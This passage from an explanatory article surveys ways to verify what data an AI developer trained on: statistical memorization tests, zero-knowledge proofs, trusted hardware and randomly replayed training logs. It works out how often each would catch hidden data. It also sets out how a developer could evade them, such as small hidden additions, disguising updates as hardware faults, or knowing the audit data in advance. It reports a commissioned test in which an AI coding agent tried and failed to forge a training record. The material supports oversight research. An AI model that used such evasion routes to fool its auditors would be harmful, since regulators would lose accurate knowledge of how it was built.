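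To counter the forged training records that Thudi and colleagues described, they also make the developer derive the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document reshuffles all the documents, so a developer can't work backwards from a finished model to a second, cleaner dataset that would have produced it.

The memorization test can't reveal data that the developer never declared, because the inspector has no copies to test. In an experiment on a 124-million-parameter model, Choi and colleagues secretly added code amounting to 5% of the data in one stretch between checkpoints. The memorization test showed nothing unusual, but the parameters had moved suspiciously far in that stretch, and retraining that stretch exposed the difference.

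They acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of the run would escape detection. In the running example, the million articles add about 0.1% to the training data. If they were spread evenly over the run, the addition to each stretch would be far smaller than the smallest one in the experiment. The inspector also needs access to the data, code and weights, as well as hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

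### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of data, and the training algorithm works backwards from the errors to find how each parameter contributed to them, then adjusts the parameters. The developer could prove in zero knowledge that it did these calculations correctly, much as it would for a classifier's scores.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, did this in less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters, trained on small photographs in batches of 64. Part of the difficulty was a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, which addition and multiplication can't express directly. In their system, the developer commits to each number's size and sign separately and proves that the two fit together. The developer can then combine similar calculations from different layers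 and training steps and prove them all at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes another system, which doesn't need the number of training steps in advance.

Training is much harder to prove for large language models. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. The update changes only a small add-on, not the main model. Most of the burden comes from the intermediate results, because the proof must account for all of them. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a single update used about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and fitted on one chip only because the system processed the layers one at a time.

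If the same ratio applied to a three-month pretraining run, the proof would take 250 years on the same machines. The true ratio would probably be worse, because pretraining changes every parameter.

Some researchers avoid proving every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the final model is to the best possible one for the committed data. This suits simple statistical models that have a single best solution for each dataset. For language models, Xia and colleagues describe a related method that proves a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training, and the main calculations for one check of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds to prove. But a language model trained on a million extra articles would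 still do well on the committed data, so neither method would reveal them.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training also keep less secret than their name suggests. Balan and colleagues note that the proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

### A design for the largest runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that these costs come from the way researchers have built such proofs so far. Their design proves randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation instead of every step of a simplified one:

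1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to its dataset, the model's starting parameters and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain.
3. Devices on the network cables record hashes of the messages that the machines send each other. Without this independent record, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened.
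4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer reruns that step and proves in zero knowledge that the entries follow from the committed data and procedure, and match the hashes.

If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries and at least 1% of all the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is about 1 in 10^20. The proof covers the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding, so the developer doesn't have to convert the model to whole numbers.

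Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Most of that, 1.6% to 8.2%, comes from making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable, an estimate based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The total excludes the extra cost of repeatability when developers split single layers across several chips, which reduces the communication speed of existing software by 64% to 89%.

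"Possible" in the title therefore means they see no fundamental obstacle. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a proof of concept to take about three years. They list 13 open problems and call a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation in training the riskiest. Nobody has produced such a proof for a full language model using the chips' own arithmetic, and if doing so turned out to be infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

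Under the design, the developer could also commit in advance that a public classifier would flag less than a stated share of its documents, and prove this from a random sample. That would work for pornography or spam, but weapons material is too rare for a random sample to find reliably.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favours a simpler version of the same idea. Devices on the network would still record the evidence, but inspectors would then rerun random samples on computers with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace the reruns only "if and when they mature". The inspectors' computers would have to handle the developer's data and model, but the method avoids the riskiest of the 13 problems.

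### Trusted hardware

A developer could instead train inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip where the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens. The chip can certify which program ran there by signing a statement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips to certify datasets and training this way. A large dataset doesn't fit inside the sealed area, so a developer could tamper with it on disk after the check. The system therefore hashes each document as the training program reads it, and combines the hashes so that the order doesn't matter. The signed statement links the program, the data it read and the resulting model. This added less than 11% to the time for common operations.

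Hardware encryption also slows training. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai, a company in this field, measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when training on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in one server. The slowdown came entirely from encrypting the traffic between chips. They didn't measure training across several servers, which is how developers train large models, and they expect encryption to be harder there.

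By these figures, trusted hardware appears to add far less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs, but the inspector has to trust the chip makers, and the developer usually controls the building where the chips are. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connections to a chip's memory or swapping chips. That exclusion is reasonable when a customer is worried about hackers, but it leaves a serious gap when the developer under inspection owns the machines, unless inspectors can seal or watch them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that governments that distrust each other may not accept a proof that depends on a few companies' chips.

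Many existing machines also lack sealed graphics chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most available sealed environments are on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. Its method keeps the model's state in the sealed processor, sends the heavy calculations to ordinary graphics chips, and recalculates a random sample of their results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar method for fine-tuning, in which the provider records hashes while training at full speed and a sealed processor later recalculates the parts the customer selects.

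### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also recalculate random samples, but with a sealed program instead of a sealed chip. The program runs beside the training software and writes a record that anyone can check afterwards.

The record begins with a one-time number, the settings, and hashes of the training code and the model's starting state. For every update, the program then does the following:

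1. It records a fingerprint of the model's parameters, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide each adjustment) and hashes of the batch of data.
2. The training software carries out the update, and the program records the new fingerprint and hash.
3. The program derives a random number from everything recorded so far, which decides whether it will replay this update. The developer can't know the answer before it has committed to the result.
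4. If the number selects the update, the program restores the earlier state, runs the update again on the recorded batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, includes a hash of the previous record, and moves to a new signing key.

Because each record contains a hash of the previous one, nobody can later delete or edit an update without breaking the chain. Each update must also start from the state where the last one ended, so a developer can't insert unrecorded training between two updates.

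Hashing billions of parameters at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed random matrix with few columns and hashes the much smaller result. A change to the model can leave this hash unchanged only if it alters many parameters at once and their effects on the result cancel exactly. In a replay, the program also compares one randomly chosen parameter, a check that is more likely to detect a change the more parameters it alters.

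The program hashes each batch as a whole, which fixes its contents. It also hashes every overlapping run of a set number of tokens, so someone with a copy of a document can check whether any part of it appears in the record. As with the exclusion proofs, this check would miss a paraphrase or translation. The method also limits the size of the training code, since a developer could otherwise hide training data in it.

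Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and replayed 1% of updates. For the 2-billion-parameter model on two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected added data that the tests by Choi and colleagues missed. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

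### How much hidden data the replays would catch

Suppose a developer secretly trains on other documents in k updates, and the program replays each update with probability p. The chance of replaying at least one dishonest update is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For one dishonest update, it is only 1%.

The million journal articles would almost certainly be detected. At an average of 10,000 tokens each, they contain 10 billion tokens. If each update uses 4 million tokens, the developer needs at least 2,500 updates to train on them all, and the chance that all of these updates escape detection is less than 1 in 10 billion. Spreading the articles thinly through the run would make detection even more likely, because hundreds of thousands of updates would then contain some of them.

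A small collection is easier to hide. A thousand papers of the same length would fit into three updates, and the replays would detect them only about 3% of the time. The 305 million tokens of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models are an amount more likely to matter. They would fill 77 updates, which gives a 54% chance of detection. Replaying 5% of updates would raise that chance to 98% but would slow training further.

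The formula assumes that a replay always exposes a dishonest update. Detection rates in the experiments closely matched the formula's predictions, but the formal guarantee is weaker than this assumption. If a developer changed the parameters directly, left the optimizer's state intact and found a change that the fingerprint didn't detect, a replay would expose the change only if it affected the one parameter that the replay compared.

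The method also depends on the sealed program, which, in the version Liu and Sharma tested, protects its signing keys by scrambling its own code. They assume that the developer can't imitate the program, extract its code or modify it, even though the developer controls the computer. They gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a valid but false record, and it failed. They didn't commission a professional security audit, and a company with a valuable model to protect could try much harder than the agent did. A sealed chip or a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly could replace the scrambled code, but would bring back some of the drawbacks that the method avoids.

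What the record can certify depends on what the developer releases:

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Data, training code and weights | Which data the developer used, and whether a given document was among them |
| Weights only | That given documents, such as test questions, were not in the training data |
| Access through an API only | Nothing |

An API lets customers send questions to a model that stays on the developer's computers. An outsider with only this access can't calculate the model's fingerprint, so they can't confirm that the record belongs to the model that answers. That rules out public checks of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A regulator with the weights, which the EU's AI Office can demand, could still use the record.

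### From two chips to thousands

No method has covered a training run anywhere near the size of the largest ones. The table compares the demonstrations with Llama 3.1, a 2024 model whose training is unusually well documented.

| Method | Largest model | Extent of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests, Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters for the basic effect, 124 million for hidden data | A full run of 8.8 billion tokens for the smaller model |
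| Zero-knowledge proof of training, Sun and colleagues | 10 million | Single updates |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning, reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion, with only an add-on trained | Single updates on one chip |
| Encrypted training, Asad and Grunseid | About 43 billion | Speed tests on eight chips |
| Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Overhead measured over 100 million tokens on two chips |
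| For comparison: Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Full training on 16,384 chips |

The Training Witnesses overhead test took about 10^18 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25, about 30 million times as many. That gap matters less for a method that handles each update separately than for one that proves the whole run at once, and Liu and Sharma found that overhead rose fairly steadily with model size. But the test used only two chips, so it can't show what problems would arise in coordinating thousands.

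Hardware errors are one such problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run the size of Llama 3.1's would suffer 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. If inspectors replayed a step where one occurred, their result would not match the developer's, and an honest developer would look dishonest. But if inspectors excused occasional mismatches, a developer could pass off hidden updates as hardware faults.

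The zero-knowledge design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. Many large models are of this type, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them per token.

### What lies outside the proof

Even a flawless proof of training can't show that classifier W labels the right documents as hazardous, and it provides little information about behaviour that nobody tested. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine published schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy or fairness, and found six at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography worked as intended, but it certified the model's results only on the audit data. A provider that knew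 those data in advance could pass the audit with a model that behaved very differently on other data. They recommend using test data independent of the model and its training data. An inspector who combines a proof of training with a weapons quiz should therefore keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to both the dataset and the model.

Synthetic text is harder to deal with. Suppose a tenth of the committed documents come from another language model whose own training data nobody filtered. The developer can prove which documents it used and how W scored them, and W should catch an open description of how to produce a nerve agent. But what that model learned may be spread across thousands of chemistry explanations that each look harmless. To trace that knowledge, the inspector would need a similar proof for that model and for any model that wrote part of its training data.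 A developer could build this chain of proofs for its own models, but not for text from a competitor that keeps no records or for the machine-written pages that its crawler collects from the web.

Each later training stage needs its own proof as well as its own commitment. Each proof has to start from the previous stage's exact final parameters, and the last one has to end with the model the developer releases. The tools partly exist for fine-tuning. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the proof fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders an update, or changes the training settings.

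Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, is harder for a proof to cover. The model writes much of its own training data, so the developer can't commit to that data beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude it for that reason. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random numbers behind each attempt, so that an auditor could reproduce what the model wrote. If another trained model grades the attempts, that model would need its own commitment. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where fixed rules can determine whether an answer is correct.

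No proof of training covers what a model looks up with a search tool after release. A developer that wants to limit what the model can look up has to control the tools as well, for example by filtering search results before the model reads them. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool.
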